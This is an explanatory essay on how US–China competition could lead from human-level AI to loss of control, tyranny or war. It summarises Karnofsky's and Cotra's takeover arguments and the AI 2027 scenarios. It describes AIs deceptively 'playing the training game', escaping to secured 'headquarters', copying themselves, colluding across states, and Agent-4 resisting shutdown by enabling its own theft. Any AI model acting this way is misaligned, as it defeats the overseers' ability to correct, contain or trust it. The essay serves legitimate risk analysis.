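# Geopolitical competition as a pathway to catastrophe from human-level AI

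## Human-level AI, rival states and the meaning of catastrophe

In debates about the risks of artificial intelligence (AI), geopolitical competition means rivalry between states or blocs, mainly the United States and China, over who builds and uses the most capable systems. Several researchers argue that this rivalry could turn the arrival of human-level AI into a catastrophe that neither government wants. A government with a rival may hurry because it fears coming second. It may also attack, or provoke an attack, before anyone has built human-level AI. In the best-known account of AI disaster, by contrast, one company or project builds a very capable AI and loses control of it.

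### What "human-level" means

Human-level AI is AI that does most cognitive work about as well as skilled people. Many sources call it artificial general intelligence, or AGI, but define it differently. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) requires the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It divides cognition into ten abilities, such as reasoning, visual processing and the storage of long-term memories, weights each at 10 percent, and counts a total of 100 percent as AGI. *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026) sets a higher standard for a narrower range of work, requiring the AI to match most experts at most of the thinking work that people do on computers. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), most contributors also require a degree of autonomy, so that the system can work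 without a person directing each step.

Human-level AI could lead to superintelligence, which is AI far better than the best people at nearly all cognitive work. Hendrycks and colleagues describe an AI that runs the whole cycle of AI research and development without human input and produces markedly more advanced successors. If that happened, a lead of a few months at the human level might soon grow into a far larger one, which explains much of the anxiety about who reaches that level first.

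Human-level AI is a blurry threshold because an AI system's abilities do not all improve together. Musser (2026) explains in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* that generality and level of intelligence are separate dimensions. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models, the kind of system behind chatbots, were general but barely articulate. When Hendrycks and colleagues scored OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, it got full marks for mathematics, zero for storing long-term memories, and 57 percent overall. They warn that a system could score 90 percent and still have a kind of amnesia that severely limits its usefulness.

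The same unevenness appears in late 2026, at a much higher level of ability. In November, AI systems helped produce a machine-verified proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture bearing on the prime numbers that had been open for 167 years, according to VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026). That month, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six models met the standard that the research group Epoch AI expects of its employees on tasks from Epoch's work. In an earlier round, the two leading models had averaged 65 percent, according to *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026).

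People looking at the same systems disagree about whether they are AGI. Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, said in September 2026 that AGI had arrived. Mollick's verdict on Claude Fable 5.2, a model from the American company Anthropic, was "almost". As AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out, there is no generally accepted test to settle the matter. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, divides the competition between states into phases according to which state has AGI, but concedes that the phases might blur if nobody can observe a clear moment of arrival. A government could then wrongly believe that its rival had reached AGI, or fail to notice that it had.

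### Misalignment and loss of control

An AI is misaligned when it pursues goals that its developers did not intend. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, describes two ways this can happen. First, developers may reward an imperfect stand-in for what they want. In one experiment, feedback on their answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that the answers were correct, but no better at answering correctly. Second, the system may learn the wrong lesson from its training. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent still went to the old spot. This error was harmless, but the same kind of error would be worrying in a system capable enough to conceal it.

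Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI that acts against their interests. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* uses a wider definition that includes people passively ceding control. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, active loss of control requires an AI with the capabilities to undermine control, a propensity to use them that way, and a deployment that gives it the opportunity. Rivalry most plainly affects deployment, because a government or company in a hurry may grant an AI wide access before good safeguards exist. Experts disagree about how likely this combination is. Using evidence from before December 2025, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* judged that then-current systems lacked the necessary capabilities, though the length of task that AI agents could complete alone had doubled about every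 seven months since 2019. That judgment is now a year old. A more recent and more sceptical paper, *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), finds loss-of-control scenarios only weakly plausible, but still recommends that public bodies keep monitoring the abilities that would make them possible.

### What counts as a catastrophe

Catastrophe here means one of three outcomes. The first is human extinction or permanent disempowerment, in which people survive but never again decide their own future. The second is war between great powers, which today means war between states with nuclear weapons. The third is lasting tyranny under a regime, perhaps a worldwide one, that nobody inside or outside it can remove. Extinction, disempowerment and lasting tyranny count as catastrophes because no one could undo them. A great-power war could kill enough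 people to count as one even if the survivors rebuilt.

A similar list appears in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), by the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US nonprofit. It names loss of control, war and authoritarian lock-in, and adds misuse by malicious or incautious actors, for instance to make biological weapons. Rivalry between states contributes to misuse less directly, mainly by giving more people access to dangerous systems. The MIRI team regards loss of control, probably ending in extinction, as the default result of building superintelligence soon. Many experts reject this view. Some expect that AI will never acquire the abilities it would need, and others expect that monitoring would catch dangerous behaviour in time.

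### Accident, misuse and structure

People usually sort the harms of a technology into accidents, where a system behaves in ways nobody intended, and misuse, where someone uses it for a bad purpose. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, argue that this leaves out a third source of harm, which they call structure. By this they mean the incentives and surroundings that push people, including competent and well-meaning ones, towards harmful or risky choices. Their test is whether the danger would have gone away if, for example, an engineer had been more careful or a criminal had lacked access. If it would have stayed much the same, the cause is structural. They compare this to an avalanche, where the steepness of the slope explains more than whatever set the snow moving.

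One of their examples is a fatal crash caused partly by pressures that better engineering alone would not have removed. In early 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed someone, and commentators blamed its vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had turned the brake off. They feared that an oversensitive brake would make their car look bad beside its competitors, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly considering cutting the self-driving unit.

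The structural effect can also run from the technology to the situation states face. Zwetsloot and Dafoe cite an interpretation of the First World War, still contested among historians, in which the railways worked as designed but their timetables forced governments into rapid, all-or-nothing mobilisation, which helped turn a largely defensive crisis into a general war. AI could have a similar effect on nuclear deterrence, which depends on each state being able to retaliate after a nuclear attack. If AI made it much easier to find a rival's submarines and missiles, that rival might escalate first in a crisis for fear of losing them, and the resulting war need not involve any AI system.

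Structural pressure is harder to relieve between states than within one. A legislature or a court can bind every car maker in a country, but no authority can bind both the United States and China. Zwetsloot and Dafoe quote Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, who expected his country to adopt autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did so and gained an advantage from the weapons' speed. That rule is reasonable for one side, but it restrains neither if both follow it and each suspects that the other has already started.

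### Who the rivals are and what they control

Writers on an "AI race" often treat three distinct rivalries as one. Companies compete with one another for customers, investors and staff, and a government can impose common rules on those within its borders. States compete for security and influence, with no authority above them to impose such rules. States also compete through companies, when a government supports, restricts or directs private firms because it treats their models as national assets. The MIRI team's scenarios show how much the government's role can vary, from a "Light-Touch" world in which private firms lead and Washington mostly watches, to a "US National Project" in which the government itself races to develop advanced AI and control it worldwide. Evidence about one rivalry does not necessarily apply to another. The Uber brake case, for example, is evidence about managers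 and markets, but a defence ministry faces different pressures.

Control over the ingredients of AI is divided. Three American companies, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build the strongest public models. Their main Chinese counterparts include DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot, which publish the weights (the numbers needed to run a copy) of many of their models. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put the best open-weight model six to seven months behind the best closed ones on cybersecurity. This is a rough guide to the gap between the two countries, though it compares open models with closed ones.

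Nvidia designs most of the leading AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them, and the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. This makes Taiwan and the Netherlands more important to the competition than their own AI models would. The US government restricts the sale of advanced chips to China, where Huawei designs alternatives. Large technology companies own most of the data centres in both countries, but they need power, land and permits, which gives governments considerable leverage over them. Only states have the armed forces to start a great-power war, although a company can lose control of an AI without any government involvement.

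### Payoffs, best responses and equilibrium

Much of the theory of races uses game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. In a simple example without AI, two farms draw on the same underground water, and each can pump lightly or heavily. The numbers are yearly profits in thousands of dollars, with Farm A's listed first.

| | Farm B pumps lightly | Farm B pumps heavily |
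|---|---|---|
| **Farm A pumps lightly** | 6, 6 | 2, 8 |
| **Farm A pumps heavily** | 8, 2 | 3, 3 |

Each number is a payoff, the value of an outcome to one player. A best response is the choice that gives a player the highest payoff, given what the other player does. If Farm B pumps lightly, Farm A does best to pump heavily, because it earns 8 instead of 6. If Farm B pumps heavily, Farm A again does best to pump heavily, because it earns 3 instead of 2. The same is true for Farm B, so both pump heavily and earn 3 each, although each would have earned 6 if both had pumped lightly. This outcome is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player can gain by changing only its own choice.

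Now suppose that a farm pumping heavily while its neighbour pumps lightly draws salt into its well and earns 5 instead of 8. Pumping lightly becomes the best response to a neighbour who pumps lightly, because 6 beats 5, but heavy pumping is still the best response to heavy pumping. The game now has two equilibria, one good and one bad, and the farms' expectations of each other decide which they reach. Disputes about AI races are often about whether the rivals are in a trap, as in the first game, or have a problem of trust, as in the second. Unlike the farms, real governments have to guess the payoffs.

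### From rivalry to catastrophe

The pathway is a chain that starts from rivalry and runs through haste or hostility to one of the catastrophes. It has three main branches:

- Rivalry → haste → too little safety work → loss of control → extinction or permanent disempowerment.
- Rivalry → haste → one state far ahead of all others → lasting tyranny.
- Rivalry → hostility → sabotage or attack → great-power war.

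Each step in this pathway could be false, and so could its starting point. CNAS thinks AGI is rising among Beijing's priorities but is not the guiding aim there that it is in Silicon Valley. Since a lone developer could also lose control of AI, the argument about loss of control must show how a rival state adds to the risk. The MIRI team argues that racing leaves developers less able to exercise caution, do the necessary research or notice signs of danger. But a government that expected a disaster to engulf both sides might slow down out of self-interest, so the size of this effect is an open theoretical and empirical question.

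The tyranny branch depends on a lead in AI turning into power over everyone else, which strategists call a decisive strategic advantage. CNAS doubts that this would happen automatically, since a state would still have to convert its AI into wealth, weapons and influence. The war branch depends on fear. Karl Mueller, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argues that leaders act on what they believe about a rival's AI, so a mistaken belief that the rival will soon be able to disarm them could be enough to make them attack. All three branches also assume that the leading state does not give up part of its lead for safety, and that the rivals do not agree on limits they can verify.

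## Takeover models with one developer, and what a rival state changes

The idea that human-level AI could take power from people owes much to two essays from 2022. Both are single-developer models, which follow one company or project and leave its rivals in the background. Holden Karnofsky's *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* considers whether AIs would win if they turned on humanity. Ajeya Cotra's *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover* explains why they might turn. Adding a rival state leaves some of this reasoning unchanged but makes some of the dangers it describes considerably worse.

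### Could human-level AIs win?

Earlier accounts of AI takeover usually relied on superintelligence. Karnofsky assumes only ordinary human skill, in enormous numbers. His argument runs as follows:

1. A developer trains an AI that can do roughly whatever a person working remotely from a computer can do.
2. Training takes far more computing than running, so the developer can immediately run a huge number of copies.
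3. The copies earn money and find more efficient ways to use computers, which allows still more copies.
4. The copies coordinate with one another against people.
5. Some of them secure a place where nobody can switch them off.
6. From there they gather enough weapons, allies and control over other computers to overpower everyone else.

To estimate the size of the AI population, Karnofsky assumes that training takes 10³⁰ operations and that running one copy takes 10¹⁴ operations per second. The computing used for training could then run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds, or roughly 317 million years. It could also run about 300 million copies for one year, which is more than 1,000 times the staff of Google and about 6 percent of the world's working-age population. One year is just a convenient period. If the training had lasted three months, the same machines could run about 1.3 billion copies at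 once for three months.

The result is sensitive to its inputs. Karnofsky assumes a running cost about a tenth of the central estimate in his source, an earlier report by Cotra. With the central estimate, the population falls to about 30 million. That is still a very large workforce, and it could work around the clock, but it would depend much more on the growth described in the third premise.

Karnofsky argues that people might not be able to stop the AIs by unplugging their servers. The AIs could recruit or blackmail people into renting property for them, or take over a company's servers while appearing to do the company's work. They might also strike a deal with a government. He calls any such refuge an "AI headquarters". Once it had enough weapons and human allies, governments might hesitate to attack it, as they hesitate to attack many small countries today. Limiting the number of AIs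 would not remove the danger either, since a single escaped AI could use the world's idle computers to copy itself.

Karnofsky assumes that the AIs would coordinate and does not argue for it. He relies on the same assumption when he considers whether many companies and governments with their own AIs would keep one another in check. He thinks they would not if the AIs have goals different from ours and are willing to cooperate across owners. The outcome would then depend on the combined strength of all AIs relative to that of all people.

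### Why might they turn?

In Cotra's account a fictional company, Magma, trains one model, Alex, to do the work of a scientist at a computer. Alex first learns to predict text and video, then to imitate what people do at a keyboard. After that it learns by reinforcement: it attempts tasks and receives a score, often from a human judge. Cotra makes three assumptions:

- Magma races forward, building the most powerful model it can without stopping short of a dangerous one.
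- This way of training keeps working as models grow, until copies of Alex can advance science by themselves.
- Magma makes only a "naive" safety effort. It corrects bad behaviour that it can see and takes no special precautions against a takeover.

She assumes racing and a naive safety effort to see where they lead, without claiming that either assumption is true. If all three assumptions hold, she thinks a takeover is more likely than not.

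In Cotra's argument, Magma rewards long-range planning because it makes Alex a better scientist, so Alex becomes a good planner. Alex also comes to understand its own situation, including who scores it and what pleases them. Cotra compares it to a student who knows how a professor's politics affect the marks. Human judges make mistakes, so a deceptive answer will sometimes score higher than an honest one. Training therefore favours a model that looks honest throughout and cheats when cheating raises its score, which Cotra calls playing the training game.

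In the laboratory this does limited harm. Then Magma releases many copies of Alex to do research, and the research soon moves too fast for people to follow. Alex could now get a higher score by taking control of the scoring than by pleasing the judges. If Alex has acquired some other aim, taking control would serve that too. If Magma catches a failed attempt and penalises it, Alex may just learn to wait for a better moment.

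Even with all these abilities, Alex would not behave this way if it had come to value honesty for its own sake. But it is hard to tell whether a model has come to hold that value. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), a detailed fictional forecast, points out that a company can write down the principles it wants a model to hold and train the model on them, but cannot yet look inside the model to check that the training worked.

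### What has aged since 2022

In Cotra's story, Alex learns almost everything in one giant training run before being deployed. She called this a simplification at the time and expected training and deployment to blur together. *AI 2027* depicts this blurring with a fictional developer that updates a model called Agent-2 every day, so its training never really ends. This removes the clear point between training and release at which a company or a foreign inspector might have tested a finished model.

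The 2022 picture of a single system that reaches human level in every area has also held up poorly, because the abilities of late-2026 models are still very uneven. A population of such AIs would be excellent at some of the work a takeover requires and might be very bad at the rest.

Karnofsky's calculation also assumes that human-level AI arrives around 2036. He noted that a later arrival would make the AI population larger. An earlier one would make it smaller. *AI 2027* imagined a company whose new data centres could train a model with 10²⁸ operations. If that were enough for human-level AI, and a copy still needed 10¹⁴ operations per second, the computing used for training could run only about 3 million copies for a year. They would outnumber Google's staff at least ten to one, but they would have to multiply many times over to rival the human population.

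The assumption of a naive safety effort is only partly out of date. AI companies now plan to use their AIs for safety and security work once those AIs are good enough at research. But according to Robert Wiblin's interview with Cotra, recorded in October 2025, no company had committed a particular share of its AI labour to this work, and competitive pressure could be irresistible once AIs are that capable.

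Cotra's most important assumption is racing forward, and one reason she gave to expect it is pressure from rivals, which comes from outside the single-developer model. If enormously powerful AI is possible, she wrote, someone will race to build it, "perhaps an authoritarian government", and everyone else will feel some pressure to get there first.

### Adding a rival to each premise

This scenario assumes that the United States leads in AI and chips, that China is its only serious competitor, and that each sees the other's sole possession of human-level AI as close to a threat to its own existence. These assumptions change almost every step of the argument.

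The most basic change is the addition of a second AI population. Copies of the same model should understand one another well, which makes the coordination Karnofsky describes more plausible. Two models from hostile countries might have quite different designs and habits, so cooperation between them is less certain. But rivalry also encourages theft. If China ran a stolen American model, the two populations could be almost identical at first, then drift apart as each learned from its own work. A state's computing supply matters less than one might expect, because on Karnofsky's figures a state with a tenth of its rival's computers could still run 30 million copies.

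Security agencies would also help choose what the AIs do and how they learn to do it. Magma wants scientific discoveries, but a defence ministry is more likely to want cyberattacks, surveillance and weapons research. This makes alignment harder, because the AI would have to serve its overseers and harm their enemies without ever going further than the overseers wanted, for instance by starting a war.

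Suppose an AI has learned to break into foreign computers, and someone asks it a harmless question, such as whether inequality is higher in the United States or in China. The AI could give a better answer by breaking into both countries' tax records. Its trainers would have to penalise the break-in at home without discouraging the same skill abroad, where they sometimes reward it. A rule with so many exceptions is harder to teach and test than "do not break into computers".

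A rival state makes it harder to pause. In the single-developer model, Magma could stop when it saw warning signs and lose some revenue. A government that stops may lose its lead. If it believes its survival depends on that lead, it will want much stronger evidence of danger before stopping, which an AI trained to hide its faults would not provide.

The state in second place has even less reason to wait. It knows human-level AI is possible, and it may have stolen part of the design. Its quickest route is to reproduce the abilities and leave out safety work that does not contribute to them. This creates a second period of danger after the first AI appears. Some researchers have hoped that later developers would copy a safe first model, since copying takes little effort. This is more plausible if the second state steals the whole model than if it steals ideas and rebuilds in a hurry. But if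 the first model is misaligned, an exact copy will be too.

Fear of attack would push research into protected sites with their own power supply, built to survive missiles and staffed by a few isolated people with strong national loyalties. A government would then have built the AIs the kind of headquarters that, in Karnofsky's account, they must obtain by trickery. But a sealed site with no outside connections could also help contain them. The outcome depends largely on whether the staff would notice misconduct and then switch off a system they believed was protecting their country.

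### Helping an enemy's misaligned AI

Rivalry adds one danger that is absent from the single-developer models. If an AI in one country begins to resist its overseers, the other country's security service may help it by offering servers, money, or access to equipment. Its officials would weigh a good chance of wrecking the enemy's AI programme, which would benefit their own side, against the risk of a catastrophe that would harm everyone. That risk is theoretical, has no clear date, and is hard to explain to a minister.

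States have made comparable bargains with people. In 1917 Germany let Lenin cross its territory by train in the hope that revolution would take Russia out of the war, which it did within a year. Unlike Lenin, a misaligned AI could copy itself, and a government that understood the danger would have good reason to refuse such a deal. The argument therefore depends on officials doubting the danger or thinking they can contain it. Secrecy makes both mistakes more likely. A security service could easily dismiss reports that the enemy's AI is misaligned as propaganda, or take them as proof that the AI has the sound judgement to oppose the enemy.

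The AI could also approach a rival state itself. *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a sequel to *AI 2027*, describes an American model, Agent-4, that expects its developer to shut it down. Agent-4 works on the company's cybersecurity and uses that position to let China's next attempt to steal it succeed. China's own leading model, which is also misaligned, studies the stolen copy and secretly joins forces with it. Later, Agent-4 spreads copies of itself across the internet and writes to the leaders of several dozen countries, claiming that Washington shut it down because it refused to be a tool of American dominance. More than a dozen governments begin to use it, and desperate ones give it control of drones and missiles.

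The scenario is fiction, so it can't establish how likely this is, but it does show that the AI need not deceive these governments about everything. They are right to fear dependence on the United States, and Agent-4 openly tells them not to trust it completely. But they wrongly think they could switch it off if it stopped serving them.

### How the rivalry could settle

Once human-level AI exists, the two states could end up in one of several positions.

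**Dominance.** One state gets the AI first and is strong enough to set the terms. This position may not last, since the loser can try to catch up. A country devastated by war might accept second place, as Germany and Japan did after 1945. Another might wait, steal what it can and help any AI that causes trouble for the winner. A third might decide that the technology is not worth having, as Brazil and South Africa did with nuclear weapons. Neither Washington nor Beijing seems likely to decide that about AI.

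At parity, both states run large populations of AIs of roughly equal ability. This is the least predictable position, because nobody knows whether the AIs would collude, and because each government would feel pressure to turn the tie into a victory.

A major war could start if one side attacks to stop the other from reaching human-level AI, or to undo its lead. The winner may still build the AI, but in a damaged country and with fewer of the people who knew how to do it safely.

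Under **joint control**, the two governments develop and manage the technology together, much as the United States proposed for atomic energy in 1946. They might do this after a frightening accident, or because they have come to agree about the danger.

Thorough safety work is slow, so it fits best with joint control or with dominance that the loser has truly accepted. In other positions, a rival is always about to catch up. Even after a quick and peaceful victory, the United States would have to choose between deploying an AI it had built in a hurry and holding it back while engineers tried to add the missing safeguards, which may be much harder than designing them in from the start. It could also offer China a share of the benefits, in the hope of removing its reason to build a less careful competitor.

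How AI could then turn against people depends on how many populations of copies there are and how well the copies within each one cooperate.

| | Copies within a population work together | Copies within a population fall out |
|---|---|---|
| **One population** | The AIs act as a bloc against people, as Karnofsky describes | People are hurt as bystanders in a conflict among AIs |
| **Two populations** | The blocs collude against both governments, or fight each other | Conflicts within and between the populations overlap |

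Single-developer models concentrate on the top left of the table. The other three possibilities matter because people could easily mistake conflict among AIs for safety, hoping to play the systems off against one another. A conflict between millions of capable AIs that run power grids and weapons could do terrible damage even if none of them intended to overthrow humanity. No one has yet argued convincingly that such large populations of AIs would stay united, or that they would split.

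### The deployment problem

Karnofsky took up competition in later essays, under the name "the deployment problem." A careful developer close to building very powerful AI may cause a disaster with its own system if it goes ahead (action risk), but if it waits, someone less careful may build a dangerous system first (inaction risk). He compares this to a race through a minefield in which a single mine can kill all the runners. For this reason, *Cold Takes on AI*, an overview of his essays, warns against treating AI only as a matter of making sure one's own country builds it first.

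A careful state can raise the risk of a global disaster by going ahead with AI when its rival will go ahead anyway. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the careful state's AI has a 10 percent chance of causing such a disaster and its rival's has a 20 percent chance. If only the rival goes ahead, the risk is 20 percent. If both go ahead, and the two risks are independent, the chance of at least one disaster is 1 − (0.9 × 0.8), or 28 percent.

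Its case improves only if a safe AI can stop or contain the rival's. If *c* is the chance that it can, the total risk is 0.1 + 0.9 × (1 − *c*) × 0.2, which is below 20 percent only when *c* is more than about 44 percent. People who say the careful side must win the race often leave this number out. They also assume they know which side is careful. Karnofsky warns that developers will be biased towards thinking their own systems safer than other people's, and two governments that distrust each other are likely to share that bias.

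A safe AI could contain a dangerous one peacefully, for example by finding and fixing the security holes it would exploit. Karnofsky also hopes that governments will watch for reckless projects and stop them, as a last resort by cyberattack or military force. This works best against a company, since attacking a nuclear-armed state could start a war. Two companies could in principle merge, or agree to deploy whichever of their systems tested as safer, but it is hard to imagine the United States or China letting the other win because its system did better on a safety test.

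### *AI 2027* and its sequel

*AI 2027* presents the deployment problem as a story. An American company called OpenBrain uses its AIs to speed up AI research while racing domestic competitors and China. The leading Chinese company, DeepCent, is about six months behind, and China has only about 12 percent of the world's AI computing. In mid-2026 the Chinese leadership brings the country's AI research under national control and starts gathering chips at one giant site. Chinese intelligence prepares to steal OpenBrain's model and worries about when to do it, since it may get only one chance. Its theft of Agent-2 intensifies the rivalry and leads to decisions driven by national security concerns.

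When OpenBrain's researchers find evidence that a later model, Agent-4, is misaligned, a committee of company leaders and officials must decide whether to keep using it. The scenario has an ending for each choice. In one, the committee keeps using Agent-4 because it fears that China will otherwise overtake the United States. The American and Chinese AIs eventually negotiate a peace treaty that is really a bargain between themselves, and the successor they design together kills almost everyone with a biological weapon. In the other, the committee slows down, brings in outside researchers and builds a more transparent AI. People survive, but a few executives and officials control a superintelligence, which gives them control over everyone else's future.

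The bad ending of *AI 2027* depends on both Cotra's argument, which explains why Agent-4 is misaligned, and the rival state, which explains why people keep using Agent-4 after seeing the evidence. Their decision to keep using it is believable. JD Vance, the US vice-president, said in a 2025 interview that he had read *AI 2027*. When asked whether the government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control, given the arms race, he said he did not know.

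Some of the scenario's events have not happened on schedule. Late in 2026, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot still release competing models, which does not look like the merged national project that the scenario had under way by mid-2026. In a note added in November 2025, the writers explained that 2027 had been their most likely year for AGI and that their median estimates were somewhat later. In July 2026 one of them, Thomas Larsen, helped publish a plan to spread the same development over perhaps a decade, under a verified slowdown by the United States and China, as Axios reported in *First look* (2026).

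The 2026 sequel makes two larger changes: OpenBrain now has two American competitors only a month behind, which is closer to the real industry, and Agent-4 resists being shut down. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead writer of *AI 2027*, concedes in a comment on *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* that the original slowdown ending was flawed because Agent-4 gave up without resisting. This matters for any plan that relies on a last-minute stop, because a decision in Washington to switch the AI off may come too late if it can find a foreign government to shelter it.

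The sequel describes benefits of competition as well as harms. It predicts that a closer race would draw effort away from safety, but gives this little weight in the story because OpenBrain was already spending only 3 percent of its computing on alignment. Competition for customers also brings powerful models out of the laboratory sooner. In the story, one of these models causes four deaths in a hospital, and the public outcry makes the government readier to act firmly when evidence against Agent-4 appears. Having more developers also makes it more likely that one of them builds an aligned AI. These benefits come mostly from companies competing in an open market. Two secret military programmes would give the public much less warning.

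### Three endings without a story

The same incentives follow from two assumptions, without any characters. The first is that AI takes over most AI research, so whoever has the best AI improves it fastest and the leader's advantage can only grow. The second is that the superpowers have no agreement to hold back. Under these assumptions, both will put the resources of the state behind the race, and it will end in one of three ways: one state becomes able to dominate all others, people lose control of the AI, or the state that is behind starts a war before it is too late.

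Much depends on what the laggard can see of the leader's progress. If progress is predictable, or the leader's research is easy to observe, the laggard's government will at some point know that it will lose everything by waiting, and a preventive attack becomes tempting. If the leader can hide its progress, the laggard may not notice that point, and the race then continues towards domination or loss of control. Secrecy might therefore lower the risk of war but raise the risks of domination and loss of control.

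In this scenario, smaller powers cannot win the race or force the superpowers to stop. They may ally themselves with one side and hope that it builds superintelligence first, keeps it under control and avoids a ruinous war. Even if it does all three, they will have no way to resist whatever it does next.

The argument depends on the claim that a lead in AI grows and outweighs every other source of power. If progress stalls before AI can automate research, the argument predicts little, although weaker AI could still disrupt nuclear deterrence or concentrate power within a country. The claim is partly testable. If leads grow, the gap between American and Chinese models should widen as AI does more of the research, so a gap that stayed at six or seven months would be evidence against the claim.

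### Electricity or the bomb?

One weakness in the case for adding a rival state is that it tends to assume human-level AI is like the atomic bomb, which a country either has or lacks and which the first owner can use at once. Electricity may be a better comparison. People adopted it for telegraphs, lighting, searchlights and submarines over many decades, and around 1919 only about 55 percent of American manufacturing used electric motors. If AI spreads like that, being first by a few months would matter little. States would gain more from using AI well than from inventing it, and there would be more time for safety work.

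AI could spread faster than electricity did, because copying software is much quicker than rebuilding a factory. But a state would still need energy, raw materials, factories and competent managers to turn 300 million AI copies into power. In Karnofsky's scenario, the AIs can do research and trade on markets from the first day, but a new drug still has to pass its trials and a new weapon still has to be manufactured. These delays give rivals less reason to fear that a short lead decides everything, and that fear is what drives them to hurry.

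A second weakness is the assumption that states are in charge of AI development. Private companies do most of the advanced work in both countries, and they may care more about customers than about their government's strategy. Political leaders might also restrain their security agencies, having seen the waste and danger of the nuclear arms race. But the US chip restrictions of October 2022 put national security ahead of American companies' sales, so governments are willing to override commercial interests. Those restrictions were also recent when people first added great-power rivalry to Karnofsky's argument, and may have made the outlook seem more hostile than it was.

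In some scenarios, one side issues a threat just before the other reaches human-level AI. These also assume that both sides can recognise that moment. If the threshold is hard to identify, a single dramatic attack is less likely, and a long series of smaller attacks may be more likely.

### What survives unchanged

Cotra's account of how training can produce a deceptive model does not mention states, and it applies equally to a company in California, a laboratory in Hangzhou or a joint project of the American and Chinese governments. A state therefore gains nothing by winning the race with a misaligned AI. Joint control would give developers more time to look for a solution but would not provide one.

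Karnofsky's calculation also holds with two states, as a claim about how quickly a trained AI can become a large population. Adding a second state divides the copies between two owners without reducing their number, and may increase it if both build more computers to compete.

His reply about the balance of power holds only conditionally. If AIs cooperate across borders, two armed camps protect people no better than one, but if they do not, each state's AIs might help to detect and resist the other's. Which case applies depends on whether AIs with different makers would find it easier to trust one another than their makers do, a question that so far has been answered only in fiction.

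## Whether the United States and China are in an arms race

Politicians, executives and journalists speak of an "AI race" between the United States and China, but they do not all mean the same kind of contest. In the strict sense, two rivals are in an arms race when each expands its military capability because the other does. They are not in an arms race if only one is reacting to the other, or if each is arming for its own reasons, such as having a powerful weapons industry.

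In commercial competition, companies compete for customers, who usually benefit. In a race to adopt a technology, countries try to put it to use sooner and more widely than others. A country that was late to bring electric motors into its factories was poorer as a result, but its neighbour's motors did it no direct harm. A race to a finishing line ends when the first to arrive wins the prize, as the race to the Moon did in 1969. An arms race has no finishing line and continues until one side can no longer afford it, the two agree to stop, or they fight.

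### When a build-up is reciprocal

Lewis Fry Richardson, an English physicist who studied the causes of war, expressed the idea in the 1930s as a pair of equations. If *x* and *y* are the armaments of two states, then:

d*x*/d*t* = *ky* − *ax* + *g*

d*y*/d*t* = *lx* − *by* + *h*

The left-hand sides are the speeds at which the two arsenals grow. The numbers *k* and *l* measure how strongly each state reacts to the other's arms, while *a* and *b* measure the restraining effect of cost. Everything else that leads a state to arm, such as old grievances or lobbying at home, goes into *g* and *h*.

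Suppose *a* and *b* are 1, and *g* and *h* are 10. If neither state reacts to the other, so that *k* and *l* are 0, each arsenal settles at 10. If *k* and *l* are 0.5, each settles at 20, and if they are 0.9, at 100. If *k* and *l* are 1 or more, the arsenals never settle.

Two countries are in an arms race in the strict sense only if each builds up in response to the other's arsenal (*k* and *l* are both above zero). Simultaneous growth in their arsenals does not prove this, because each country could be building for reasons unrelated to the size of the other's arsenal (*g* and *h*). A government also has to react to an estimate of its rival's arsenal, so it can race against a build-up that is not happening.

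### Five races

In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, a paper for the research organisation RAND, Jackson (2026) divides national competition in AI into five races. The division comes from earlier work by Colin Kahl, Jim Mitre and Joel Predd.

| Race | What winning would mean | Kind of competition |
|---|---|---|
| To develop AGI | Getting there first | A race to a finishing line, if there is a line |
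| To adopt AI across the economy | Faster growth | A race to adopt |
| To dominate the global AI ecosystem | Other countries use your chips, models and standards | Mostly commercial, with government help |
| To apply AI in the armed forces and intelligence services | Greater military power | An arms race, if each side is reacting to the other |
| To avoid a race to the bottom in safety | No large disaster caused by AI | Both sides win or both lose |

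The race to develop AGI would become part of an arms race if governments wanted AGI mainly for its military uses. But it is not clear that anyone would recognise when AGI had been achieved, and Jackson doubts that the winner would benefit immediately. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding distinguishes the sprint to develop advanced AI from the marathon of putting it to use. Jackson adds that accidents will slow countries down as they adopt it. A country that develops advanced AI later but copes better with its failures could end up with more of the benefits. If Jackson is right, a government has less reason to panic about coming second, unless the first country to develop advanced AI can use its lead to end the longer competition over its use.

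### The security dilemma

Two states can end up in an arms race even though neither wants to attack the other. The political scientist John Herz named this problem the security dilemma in 1950. When one state takes a step to make itself safer, it makes its rival less safe, and the rival, unsure of the first state's motives, responds in kind. Robert Jervis argued in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978) that the dilemma's severity depends on two variables.

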